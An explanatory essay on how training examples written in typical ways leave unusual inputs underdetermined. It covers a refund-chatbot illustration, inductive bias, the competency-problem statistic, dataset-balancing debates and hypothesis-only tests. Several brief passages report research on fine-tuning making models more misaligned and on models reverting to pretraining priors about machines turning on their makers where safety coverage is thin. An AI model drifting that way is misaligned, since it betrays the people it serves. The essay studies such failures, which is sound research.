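# How an author's typical training examples leave unusual cases unconstrained

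## What training examples fix and what they leave open

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behavior from examples. Someone pairs each input with the output they want, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match. In use, the model also produces outputs for inputs unlike any of the examples, and the examples only partly determine those outputs. This matters because the people and models that write training examples tend to write the most obvious cases, in their usual wording.

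Language models, the systems behind chatbots, train in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of general text. It can then continue almost any document, but it does not yet behave like an assistant. It learns to do so through *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Some of these examples are demonstrations, which pair a prompt with the answer the model should give. Others are *preference data*, pairs of responses to the same prompt with a label for the one judged better. Safety data can take either form and covers both requests that a model should refuse or handle carefully and harmless requests that look dangerous.

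### Who writes the examples

An *example author* is the person, team or model that writes the examples a model is trained on. Crowdworkers (people paid by the task, usually online) and researchers once did most of this work. Models now do much of it, from instructions that people write.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, describes its training data in unusual detail. The chat version trained on demonstrations for 2,152,112 prompts and on preference pairs for another 259,922. Some of the prompts came from real people, including about 302,000 demonstration prompts from WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with a chatbot. Models wrote most of the answers. The team replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers in older collections with answers by GPT-4.1. OpenAI models wrote the whole of some 200,000 dialogues about using software tools, including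 the users' requests and the tools' replies. The demonstrations include 110,295 safety prompts, about 5 percent of the total, from only three collections.

Commercial developers disclose less, but the mix looks similar. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company generated data with earlier GPT models and uses specialized models to add examples where they are scarce; it lists instruction following and safety among the possible uses. OpenAI also worked with experienced professionals on examples of office work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions synthetic data from other models, and crowd workers who choose between responses, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behavior.

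These authors cannot write cases that do not occur to them. They also often reuse a good opening line, which then becomes a *template*, a fixed wording or structure repeated across many examples.

### Two hundred refund dialogues

Suppose a shop wants a chatbot to handle refunds, and its policy is to refund anyone with a receipt. An author writes 200 dialogues but pictures only two sorts of customer, so every polite customer has a receipt and every rude one has lost it. In all 200 dialogues, the assistant correctly follows the policy when it refunds the polite customers and turns the rude ones away.

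The rules "refund if there is a receipt" and "refund if the customer is polite" both fit all 200 training examples. Two other rules also fit, and the four lead to different decisions only for customers the author never wrote about.

| Rule that fits all 200 dialogues | Polite, no receipt | Rude, with receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Refund if there is a receipt | Refuse | Refund |
| Refund if the customer is polite | Refund | Refuse |
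| Refund only if both hold | Refuse | Refuse |
| Refund if either holds | Refund | Refund |

This is *underdetermination*, meaning that several different behaviors fit the training examples equally well. The polite customer without a receipt is an *off-distribution input*, a kind of input that is absent or very rare in the training examples. Ordinary testing does not expose the problem, because if the author sets aside 20 of the 200 dialogues as a test, all four rules score 20 out of 20.

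Machine-learning researchers usually call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) applies the word to a training process that can return many models with equally strong scores on held-out data from the same source. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring underspecification by the number of ways to fit the data that yield different off-distribution predictions. The second definition is closer to what matters to the shop, because two models that differ internally but treat every customer alike pose no problem.

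Politeness in these dialogues is an *annotation artifact*, a pattern that predicts the label only because of how someone wrote or collected the examples. "Refund if polite" is a *shortcut*, a rule that a model learns from an artifact in place of the intended rule. A *partial-input baseline*, a model that sees only part of each example, can reveal artifacts by testing whether that part is enough to predict the label. A model trained on these dialogues with every mention of a receipt deleted would still predict every refund from politeness alone.

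### Counting the open cases

The training examples left out two kinds of customer. A rule could treat each kind in either of two ways, so 2² = 4 rules fit the examples. That number doubles with each additional kind left out.

Suppose the shop describes each conversation by ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the customer has a receipt, is polite, has opened the product, or bought it this month. These features make 2¹⁰ = 1,024 kinds of case. Authors return to familiar situations, a habit that researchers have modeled as rejection sampling, in which the author thinks of many cases and discards the ones with unusual features. So suppose the author writes 1,000 examples that cover only 60 kinds, leaving 964 without a label. Each of those could get "refund" or "refuse" independently of the others, so 2⁹⁶⁴ complete policies (a number with 291 digits) fit every example. Another 1,000 examples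 of the same 60 kinds would not rule out any of these policies.

*Coverage* is the share of the kinds of input met in use that the training examples represent. If all 1,024 kinds turn up in the shop, coverage is 60/1,024, a little under 6 percent. Coverage doesn't measure how often each kind occurs, so the 60 familiar kinds might well account for 99 of every 100 conversations. A shop with 100,000 conversations a month would then have 1,000 in which the examples don't determine the response.

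The model is crude. Real conversations can't be fully described by ten yes-or-no features, and somebody has to choose the features. Adding an eleventh would double the number of kinds and split each of the 60 covered kinds in two, perhaps with examples in only one half. Any figure for coverage depends on the list of features, and the people who write the list overlook the same things as the author.

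### What settles the cases the examples leave open

Most of those 2⁹⁶⁴ policies grant and refuse refunds with no pattern, but training does not choose among them at random. *Inductive bias* is whatever, other than the examples, makes training settle on one behavior that fits the examples rather than another. The network's design and the training procedure both contribute to it.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, ran the counting exercise with real networks. They used seven yes-or-no features, which give 128 possible inputs, and trained networks on 64 of them until the networks got all 64 right. There are 2⁶⁴ rules (about 2 × 10¹⁹) that fit such a training set, and a learner that picks among them at random does no better than chance on the other 64 inputs. The networks did much better when the true rule was simple, because they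 are strongly biased toward simple rules. To check that this bias was responsible, the researchers weakened it by widening the spread of the networks' random starting values. The networks with the weaker bias still fit the 64 training inputs perfectly, but they did significantly worse on the rest when the true rule was simple. Both kinds of network did poorly on very complex rules.

So a bias toward simplicity helps only where the truth is simple. The "no free lunch" theorems show that no learner beats any other on average over all conceivable problems. In response, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* that real problems are disproportionately simple and that neural networks favor simplicity too. I see no reason to doubt this for most of a shop's business, but it is less reassuring for exceptions.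 In the experiments by Mingard and colleagues, the rule that a strongly biased network most often settled on was typically simpler than the true one, and simplifying a refund policy removes its exceptions.

A language model also starts fine-tuning with a *pretraining prior*, the behavior it learned from general text before being trained as an assistant. General text contains many shop policies that depend on receipts and few that depend on manners, so a pretrained model may well learn the receipt rule even though the 200 dialogues do not require it.

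The prior can settle many cases that the training examples don't cover. Hewitt (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, reports that a model fine-tuned on a narrow kind of request, such as poetry, will follow many other kinds of instructions, including requests for recipes. The model drops the style of its training examples on requests far from them, so it doesn't write the recipes as verse. *LIMA* (2023) describes a model that gives competitive answers to a wide range of prompts after fine-tuning on 1,000 carefully curated examples. A model can therefore respond well in cases that its examples leave unconstrained. But the *LIMA* model was less robust than commercial ones, and an adversarial prompt could often lead it to give a weak response.

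A developer who relies on a model's prior is relying on something the fine-tuning examples do not control. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave models identical fine-tuning but changed the documents they were trained on beforehand, and the models ended up with different values. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that the same fine-tuning data made some snapshots of a model more misaligned and others slightly safer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that a model tends to revert to its pretraining prior wherever safety training has too little coverage. That prior comes from general text, which includes a lot of science fiction about machines that turn on their makers.

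Inductive bias can even win against the examples. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, set out the argument with a result from Bayesian statistics. Take a simple rule that fits slightly badly and a complex rule that fits well. Write *g* for the gap in average error per example and *c* for the gap in complexity, on a suitable technical measure. Leaving out smaller terms, the simple rule remains the more probable one as long as

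*n* / log *n* < *c* / *g*,

where *n* is the number of examples. With *c* = 2 and *g* = 0.01, the right-hand side is 200, and the complex rule takes over only after about 1,460 examples. Now suppose the refund author adds a few polite customers without receipts. "Refund if polite" no longer fits, but if such customers are rare in the data its average error is tiny, *g* is close to zero, and the shortcut could survive a great many examples. The theorem concerns idealized Bayesian learning, which ordinary training only resembles, so the numbers are no guide to practice. The direction of the effect is plausible all the same: a token exception may not be enough.

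### Preference data and reward models

Preference data contain only comparisons between responses, without the right answer that a demonstration provides. Developers commonly use these comparisons to train a *reward model*, which scores responses, and then train another model to produce responses that score highly.

The standard recipe assumes that the probability of a judge preferring one response over another depends on the difference between their scores. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, gives the formula for a prompt *x* and responses *y*₁ and *y*₂:

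P(*y*₁ preferred to *y*₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂))),

where *r* is the score. If two replies to a customer score 5 and 3, the first wins about 88 percent of the time. If they score 105 and 103, it also wins 88 percent of the time. One can add any constant to all the scores for a given prompt and every predicted preference stays the same. Preference data thus constrain only score differences between responses to the same prompt. They do not establish that a reply is good in any absolute sense, and they do not make a score of 5 for one customer's reply comparable with a 5 for another's.

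Preference pairs need to cover a range of responses as well as prompts. Zhao points out that if every rejected response is obviously bad, a model may learn coarse habits of format and refusal from the pairs without learning subtle truthfulness. For many of the *Olmo 3* pairs, no judge compared the two responses. The preferred one came from a large model and the rejected one from a much smaller model, on the assumption that the large model's would be better. When judges do choose, they may have *typicality bias*, a tendency to prefer familiar text even when it is no better. A reward model trained on their choices would then score an unusual but correct answer too low.

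### Wrong labels, skewed associations and missing cases

The term "bad data" covers at least three different faults that can cause failures of this sort, and they need different repairs.

A wrong label is a mistake in an example, such as a dialogue in which the assistant refuses a refund even though the customer has a receipt. A careful reader can find the mistake and correct it.

A skewed association can exist even when every label is right and every kind of case is included. D'Amour and colleagues cite a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn markings around lesions they already thought cancerous. The doctors may have known things that a photograph does not show. A model that uses the ink would then beat one that ignores it on any test from the same source, but it would fail on unmarked lesions. In the shop, this would happen if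 customers of all four kinds appeared in the dialogues, but the text often left out the receipt while manners predicted the outcome 95 times in 100. More dialogues in the same proportions would only strengthen the association, so the author has to change the proportions or put the missing information into the text.

The problem with the original 200 dialogues is a missing case, so rereading them turns up no error. D'Amour and colleagues offer a way to tell a missing case from a skewed association, which is to train the same model several times, changing only the random starting point. If the data push toward a bad rule, every run should show the same defect, but if they leave the matter open, the runs can differ. I think disagreement between runs is more informative than agreement. Disagreement shows that the examples left something open, while agreement may mean only that all the runs share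 an inductive bias.

The boundary between a skewed association and a missing case is not sharp either. If the association between manners and receipts rises from 95 percent to 100, the examples no longer include any exceptions, and those exceptions become the missing case.

No developer can write every case. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge this for Claude's safety training, and *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) treats a gap between curated training tasks and actual use as inevitable. Developers can have models write more examples, in the hope that some fall outside the familiar kinds. They can also use *adversarial data collection*, in which authors are asked to find inputs that a given model gets wrong. An author testing the refund bot this way might pose as a charming customer with no receipt. If the bot happens to refuse, it has made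 no mistake, so a rule that keeps only the bot's mistakes would leave that dialogue out of the training set.

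## A mathematical model of an author's habits

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) describes authors' habit of returning to familiar cases with a simple probability model. The model gives the strength of the misleading pattern that a habit leaves in the data, and the number of examples needed to distinguish that pattern from chance.

### The competency assumption

To measure a bias, one first has to decide what unbiased data would look like. Gardner and colleagues assume that in a language-understanding task no single feature should carry any information about the label. A feature here is usually the presence of one word. With two labels, 0 and 1, the assumption is that

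P(label 1 | *x*) = 0.5

for every feature *x*. They call a task that meets this condition a competency problem.

When the task is to decide whether a movie review is favorable, the word "amazing" predicts the label well because it appears mostly in praise. But a competent reader also understands "not amazing" and "amazing that anyone paid for this" by working out how the words combine. A model that relies on "amazing" alone has learned a habit of reviewers, which is how often they use the word in praise. In the refund shop, the same assumption would require that half of all polite customers qualify for a refund.

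This is a strong assumption, and several researchers reject it. The derivation is easier to follow if one grants it for now.

### An author who discards cases

In Gardner and colleagues' model, an author draws candidate cases from a balanced pool. If a candidate has feature *x* and label 0, the author discards it with probability *r* and draws another. The model describes only which cases end up in the data, not how the author thinks, so it treats a case the author never thought of the same as one the author considered and dropped.

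Suppose 200 candidates contain *x*, 100 with each label. The author keeps all 100 with label 1 and, on average, 100(1 − *r*) of those with label 0. Replacements come from the same pool and pass through the same filter, so they leave the proportions alone. Among the kept examples that contain *x*,

P(label 1 | *x*) = 100 / (100 + 100(1 − *r*)) = 1 / (2 − *r*).

An author with no habit (*r* = 0) produces a share of 0.5. An author who discards a fifth of the candidates with *x* and label 0 (*r* = 0.2) produces a share of 1/1.8, or 0.556. At *r* = 1 the share is 1, as in the 200 refund dialogues, where every polite customer has a receipt.

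To decide whether an observed share *p* could be an accident, Gardner and colleagues use a standard statistic:

*z* = (*p* − 0.5) / (0.5 / √*n*),

where *n* is the number of examples that contain *x*. The denominator is the typical size of a chance deviation, so *z* counts how many such deviations separate the data from perfect balance. For *r* = 0.2 and 1,000 examples containing *x*, *z* is about 3.5. With 10,000 examples it is about 11.

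More data from the same author doesn't remove the habit. The share stays near 0.556 while the chance variation around it shrinks, so a learner gets stronger evidence that *x* predicts label 1. With 1,000 examples, the data are nearly 500 times as probable if the true share is 0.556 as if *x* is uninformative. With 10,000 examples, that factor exceeds 10²⁶. In Gardner and colleagues' model, the expected deviation from the competency assumption is constant and only the evidence for it grows, although they describe larger datasets as deviating more.

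### Several authors

Using several authors dilutes a habit only if some of them lack it. Suppose ten authors contribute equal numbers of examples containing *x*, and only one of them has the habit with *r* = 0.2. The average share falls to (9 × 0.5 + 0.556) / 10, or about 0.506. If all ten have the habit, the average is 0.556, the same as with one author who has it.

| Examples containing *x* | *z* if all ten authors share the habit | *z* if one in ten has it |
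|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 11 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 35 | 3.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 111 | 11 |

Adding nine authors without the habit makes the deviation ten times smaller, so it takes a hundred times as much data to reach the same *z*. The deviation would cancel completely only if other authors had the opposite habit and discarded cases with *x* and label 1.

How much a larger team helps therefore depends on where the habits come from. More authors dilute personal habits, which *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) reports in three datasets. Gardner and colleagues expect other habits to be common to everyone, because people share stereotypes and a language's usual word frequencies, and because they read the same instructions. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022) found that, across 14 datasets, an average of 72.7 percent of the sample examples in the instructions followed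 one dominant wording pattern, which crowdworkers could easily copy. A single language model that writes a whole dataset is an extreme case, since the same set of habits affects every example.

### Tests on real datasets

Gardner and colleagues first applied the statistic to SNLI, a dataset for natural language inference. In this task, a model reads two sentences, the premise and the hypothesis, and decides whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). With three labels, the balanced share is one third instead of one half. They tested about 28,000 words, and correcting for that many tests raises the threshold for *z* to about 5. At that threshold, the test would miss a habit of *r* = 0.2 in the two-label example above until about 2,000 examples contained the word. Finding no significant words in a small dataset is therefore weak evidence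 that its authors had no habits.

A very large number of words in SNLI exceeded the threshold. Some were extremely skewed, like "nobody", which appears in 2,368 contradictions and only 13 other training examples. Many others were ordinary words that appeared slightly more often with one label, such as "for" and "to" with neutral and "there" and "near" with entailment. Earlier searches had ranked words by how unevenly they were distributed across labels, so they missed common words with a small imbalance over thousands of examples.

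To test whether a word's small bias toward a label affects a model, Gardner and colleagues gave single words on their own to a language model fine-tuned on SNLI. For each label, they compared the 50 words with the highest *z* to the 50 with the lowest. The model's average probability for the label was higher with the high-*z* words, by 14.7 percentage points for entailment, 12.5 for contradiction and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a similar dataset about a hundredth the size, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points. The researchers attributed this to RTE's size, which fits their theory, but they also used a different model for RTE. Such models are not normally given single words, so, as the researchers acknowledge, the results may not reflect how the models treat the same words in a sentence.

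They also applied the statistic to grammar, using sentences from the English Web Treebank, a collection of web text with grammatical labels. In "we ate spaghetti with forks" the last phrase belongs to the verb, and in "we ate spaghetti with meatballs" it belongs to the noun. Many combinations of verb and preposition were associated with one reading at or near statistical significance. Some of these associations are facts of English: after "have", a phrase starting with "of" almost always belongs to the noun. The statistic can't separate such facts from an author's habits.

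The model also suggests a repair. If editors revise existing examples so that a word stays in place but the correct label flips with probability *s*, the share of label 1 changes from *p* to *p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*s*. This is 0.5 for any *p* if *s* = 0.5. If every edit flips the label, a share of 0.556 merely becomes 0.444. Gardner and colleagues checked this against two existing sets of edits. In BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the median rate of label changes per word was 0.43, and almost all words in the edited questions fell within the range expected by chance. Editors of IMDb movie reviews had changed the label every time, and the edited reviews showed no apparent improvement. The full result assumes that features, edits and label changes are independent, which human editors can't achieve, so Gardner and colleagues treat it as a guideline.

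### Cases that appear under neither label

The statistic detects only lopsided habits. Suppose the author also discards candidates with *x* and label 1, with probability *q*. The share becomes

P(label 1 | *x*) = (1 − *q*) / ((1 − *q*) + (1 − *r*)),

which is 0.5 whenever *q* = *r*, however large both are. A refund author who drops 99 of every 100 gift returns, whatever the right decision, leaves a few balanced examples and a *z* near zero. If the author never writes about gifts at all, *n* is zero and *z* has no value. Every dialogue in the dataset could then pass the test while the bot's behavior toward people returning gifts remained completely open.

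Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, showed that such a gap can hurt a model's performance. From MNLI, another inference dataset, they kept only pairs in which more than 80 percent of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise, and they balanced the labels. A model trained on these pairs did poorly on pairs with less than 20 percent overlap, especially where the right answer was entailment. Word overlap had not predicted the label in training, so an artifact could not explain the poor results. The high-overlap pairs often depend on synonyms, such as "whole week" and "entire week". The low-overlap pairs can require knowledge of the world, such as that northern Canada is cold, and the model had seen few pairs of that kind in training.

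In a second version, the researchers split the data by whether the hypothesis ended in two exclamation marks, which they had added themselves. The model then did about equally well on the kind left out of its training data. Leaving out a kind of case seems to hurt performance when that kind requires something the model can't learn from the cases in the dataset.

A training set can also lack combinations of familiar words. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (Schwartz and Stanovsky, 2022) constructs a training set of four phrases, with "very good" and "not bad" labeled positive and "very bad" and "not good" labeled negative. Each word occurs once with each label, so *z* is zero for every word. A model could fit the set by learning what the words mean or by memorizing the four pairs. The two solutions give different answers on "not very good", which is negative but contains the pair "very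 good", memorized as positive.

### Should authors balance their data?

If single words ought to be uninformative, an obvious remedy is to add, remove or reweight examples until they are. The critics' first objection is that words predict labels even when no author has a bad habit. Eisenstein (2022) illustrates this in *Informativeness and Invariance* with an artificial grammar for restaurant reviews. Suppose 90 percent of happy diners write that the food was delicious and the other 10 percent that it wasn't disappointing, while 90 percent of unhappy diners write that it was disappointing and the other 10 percent that it wasn't delicious. If the two groups are equally large, 90 percent of the reviews with "delicious" are favorable. An author with *r* = 0.89 would produce the same figure by discarding examples, but here nobody discarded any. Every word would be uninformative only if diners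 used negation exactly half the time and their verdicts did not depend on the dish. A realistic grammar would add many more such conditions.

Eisenstein recommends that developers concentrate on a narrower class of correlations. If diners happen to love pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict positive sentiment in "the pizza was amazing". Replacing "pizza" with "movie" doesn't change the sentiment, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. Only the correlation with "pizza" is spurious in the causal sense, and telling the two apart takes knowledge of the task. Joshi and colleagues similarly distinguish irrelevant features from features that are necessary but not sufficient, such as the word "not", which a model has to use but can't rely on alone.

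Schwartz and Stanovsky add that balancing has no natural stopping point. Their four phrases show that balancing single words leaves misleading pairs, and balancing pairs leaves misleading triples. Balancing combinations of every size destroys the task. Suppose the label is 1 when exactly one of two features is present. Neither feature alone predicts the label, but the two together determine it. Balancing the pairs would mean adding every combination again with the opposite label, which would leave nothing to learn.

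They also think full balance is undesirable, because a reader needs defaults. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so it is sensible to assume this until the context suggests otherwise. They would rather have authors write more examples with negation, sarcasm and metaphor, and let models decline to answer when there is too little context. They make an exception for social stereotypes, which a developer may not want as defaults.

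In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues accept that a developer who wants to sort ordinary reviews accurately should exploit the word "amazing". They want balanced data for testing, and presumably teaching, an understanding of how language expresses sentiment. When the concern is unusual cases, the two positions conflict less than they seem to, because examples of "not amazing" can teach a model when to override the default positive reading without making the word uninformative overall.

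How much harm the "amazing" correlation does is uncertain. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model to edit suspicious features out of examples while preserving the meaning, then checked whether a trained classifier's prediction changed. Of ten features that predicted the label on MNLI, the BERT classifier relied on nine and the RoBERTa classifier on six. For sentiment words, the count was zero of five on one dataset and zero of eight on another. This is some evidence that a model need not learn a correlation in its data as a shortcut. But if an edit replaces "amazing" with "wonderful", a model that only counts positive words would also keep its prediction, so the result doesn't show that the classifier can handle sarcasm.

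Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022) make the practical case for balancing in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*. They had a language model write new inference examples and used the *z* statistic to reject those that would reinforce an existing artifact. A generator trained on SNLI in the ordinary way reproduced the data's artifacts so often that the filter would have rejected about 85 percent of its output, so they also trained it to avoid the flagged features. Training on the cleaned data raised accuracy on a hard subset of SNLI from 80.3 to 82.8 percent but lowered it on the ordinary test from 90.5 to 88.1. Training on a cleaned version of MNLI raised accuracy on HANS, a test designed so that the word-overlap shortcut fails, from 54.4 to 67.7 percent. Larger models gained less. Schwartz and Stanovsky accept that partial balancing of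 this kind can help.

Reweighting existing examples looks less promising. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) changed the weights of SNLI examples in training to bring 3,866 words closer to balance. The average gap from balance fell from 0.057 to 0.040, but models trained on the reweighted data still did significantly better when a word came with its usual label. In a sample of 200 word pairs, the average gap rose from 0.059 to 0.122, which may be how the models recovered the old associations.

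Serrano and colleagues suggest another explanation, which is that heavier weights don't add variety. To balance "nobody" on its own, each of its 13 exceptions would have to count about 364 times as much as each of the 2,368 contradictions. But the model would still have only 13 examples from which to learn how else the word is used.

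## Tests that hide part of the input

The *z* statistic checks features that someone has listed in advance, usually single words. Authors also have habits of length, phrasing and emphasis. Nobody can list them all, but a partial-input baseline doesn't need a list. A researcher deletes part of every training and test example, trains a new model on what remains and compares it with a majority baseline, which always gives the most common label.

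### One sentence for each label

The best-known results date from 2018 and concern natural language inference. To build the SNLI dataset, researchers showed crowdworkers a photo caption as the premise and asked for three hypotheses: one definitely true (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one definitely not true (contradiction). MultiNLI (MNLI) used the same method with premises from fiction, letters, telephone calls and other sources. In both datasets, workers started from a label and wrote a sentence to fit it.

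One SNLI premise is "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." For the entailment, the worker wrote the safely vague "There are at least three people on a loading dock." The neutral hypothesis adds a motive, that she sells the sticks "to help provide for her family." In the contradiction, she is "not taking money for any of her sticks."

Without the premise, a person reading the third sentence can't know whether it is a contradiction. A classifier trained on half a million other hypotheses can still guess the label, because workers often used negation when writing contradictions. They also tended to add a purpose for neutral hypotheses and to replace exact numbers with phrases like "at least" for entailments. The classifier could label all three sentences correctly from these habits alone.

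Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, ran this test with fastText, a simple classifier that uses only words and pairs of adjacent words. It labeled 67.0 percent of SNLI's test hypotheses correctly, compared with 34.3 percent for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9 and 52.3 percent, compared with about 35 percent for that baseline. Labeling half the SNLI examples correctly and guessing at random among the three labels for the rest would also give about 67 percent.

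Many small habits contributed to that score. None of the five words most strongly tied to contradiction appeared in more than 3.2 percent of contradictions. One was "sleeping", which rules out almost any activity in a photo, and another was "cat", probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. Entailments were short and neutral hypotheses were long. Workers seem to have written some entailments just by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8 percent of entailments use only words found in it, compared with 0.2 percent of the other hypotheses. The instructions may have caused some of these habits. Their sample premise described two dogs running through a field, and the sample answers included "animals", "outdoors" and puppies running "to catch a stick".

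Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, gave a neural network only the hypotheses from ten datasets, and it beat the majority baseline on six. In proportion to the majority baseline, the gains were largest on SNLI (69.0 percent against 34.3) and MultiNLI (about 55 against 35), the only two whose hypotheses people had written specifically for the dataset. Sentences generated by a program can also leak the label. In the SPR dataset, a program had produced the sentences from templates, and the network scored 86.6 percent without the premise, compared with 80.6 for the best published model that used the whole input.

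The network gained nothing only on the four smallest datasets, which each have about 10,000 examples or fewer. A classifier may need more examples than that to pick up a weak habit, so these results are little evidence that the four are clean. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that the test also succeeds on inference data that language models wrote.

### Multiple-choice tests without the questions

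Authors also have to invent the wrong options in a multiple-choice test. They do this knowing the right answer, and the options they invent may share a style. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small language model, to pick the right option without seeing the question.

| Test | Chance (%) | Accuracy from the options alone (%) |
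|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50 | 83 |
| GoldenSwag (everyday situations) | 25 | 93 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25 | 39 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10 | 41 |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10 | 34 |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10 | 51 |

Several of these tests are revisions of older ones. In the original TruthfulQA, the right answer was often the odd one out among four options, so its maintainers cut the options to two. GoldenSwag is a subset of HellaSwag selected to remove flaws. Without the question, models that are only prompted do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned classifier did better, scoring 93 percent on GoldenSwag and 87 percent on HellaSwag. MMLU-Pro added wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo, and the classifier's lead over chance grew from 14 points to 31.

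Larger models can do this without special training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 language models only the answer options from 1,000 questions in each of three tests. All 12 scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7 percent on ARC, a test of grade-school science. Asking the models to reason before answering improved their scores in 15 of the 36 combinations of model and test.

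A score above chance can also come from a preference for one position in the list. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, hid the questions of an official exam for Ukrainian judges, which has four options per question. On a subset of the exam, the model Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2 percent. It chose option A 92 percent of the time, and A was correct for 29 percent of the questions. The score expected from position preference alone can be calculated by multiplying the share of a model's answers in each position by the share of correct answers there, then adding the four products. For Llama this gives 28.7 percent, so only the remaining half a point could come from the content of the options. GPT-5.6 had almost no position preference and scored 51.5 percent on the same questions, 26.5 points above the score expected from its preference alone.

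### Grading a solution without the problem

A reward model's score for an answer ought to depend on the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this for mathematics in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. Their reward models estimate the probability that a solution is correct, and learned from solutions marked right or wrong rather than from preference pairs. A language model wrote up to 32 solutions to each problem, and the reward models scored the solutions with the problem present and with it removed.

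Removing the problem changed the ranking of the solutions less than removing half of the solution did. The researchers also measured how often the top-ranked solution was correct, averaged over four sets of problems. The first two rows below use the same base model, with a smaller and a larger reward model ranking 16 solutions. The last row uses a much weaker base model and a different reward model, with eight solutions.

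| Base model and reward model | No selection | Problem shown | Problem removed | Wrong problem shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Skywork 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B, Skywork 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |

In the first row, selection adds 2.1 points when the reward model is given the problem and 1.7 when it isn't. Both gains are so small that the 0.4-point difference is not very informative, and the last row is the better test. There, selection adds 10.4 points with the problem and 7.4 without it, so most of the gain, but not all of it, comes from the solution alone.

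Xu and colleagues conclude that the reward models check whether a solution is internally consistent and hardly use the problem. The last column of the table is evidence against the second claim. Giving the reward models the wrong problem eliminated the benefit of selection in the Llama test, which would not have happened if they ignored the problem. More likely, deleting the problem removes little information because a worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and goal. The danger would be solutions that correctly answer a slightly different problem, since nothing in such a solution looks wrong by itself.

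### Whether a model uses the leak

A hypothesis-only classifier can only use the leak. A model that also sees the premise might use the leak or learn the task properly, and it would do well on the ordinary test either way. Gururangan and colleagues tried to distinguish these possibilities by splitting the test examples into easy ones, which their classifier had labeled correctly without the premise, and hard ones, which it had not. The best of three models that saw the premise got 93.4 percent of SNLI's easy examples right and 72.7 percent of the hard ones. They inferred that such models rely heavily on artifacts. That is plausible, but the easy examples may also be easier for other reasons.

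A more direct test changes the premise but not the hypothesis. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took examples that simple models had labeled correctly, most of them probably through artifacts, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. In one example, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise placed her in a green field, which contradicted the hypothesis. The new premise puts her on the ox in the Sahara, so the hypothesis follows. A model that used only the hypothesis would still answer "contradiction".

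A RoBERTa language model fine-tuned on ordinary SNLI got about 73 percent of 300 such examples right, compared with 91 percent on the normal test. It therefore used the premise most of the time, despite the artifacts in its training data. Its accuracy was at least 76 percent for five of the six kinds of label change, but only 42 percent when the label changed from neutral to entailment. The title's "but they don't" is too strong for that last group, where the model may have relied more on wording typical of neutral hypotheses than on the premise. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) applies the same idea to models that diagnose where an AI agent went wrong. It moves a cue within the record of the agent's run, leaves the error in place, and checks whether the diagnosis changes.

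These tests require someone to suspect a cue or to edit examples by hand. *UNMASK*, a 2026 method by Ravuru and Srivastava, automates both steps. A language model reads unlabeled examples and proposes patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any input. The method keeps a pattern only if it predicts a label in two separate parts of the data. It then edits the pattern out to see whether a classifier relies on it.

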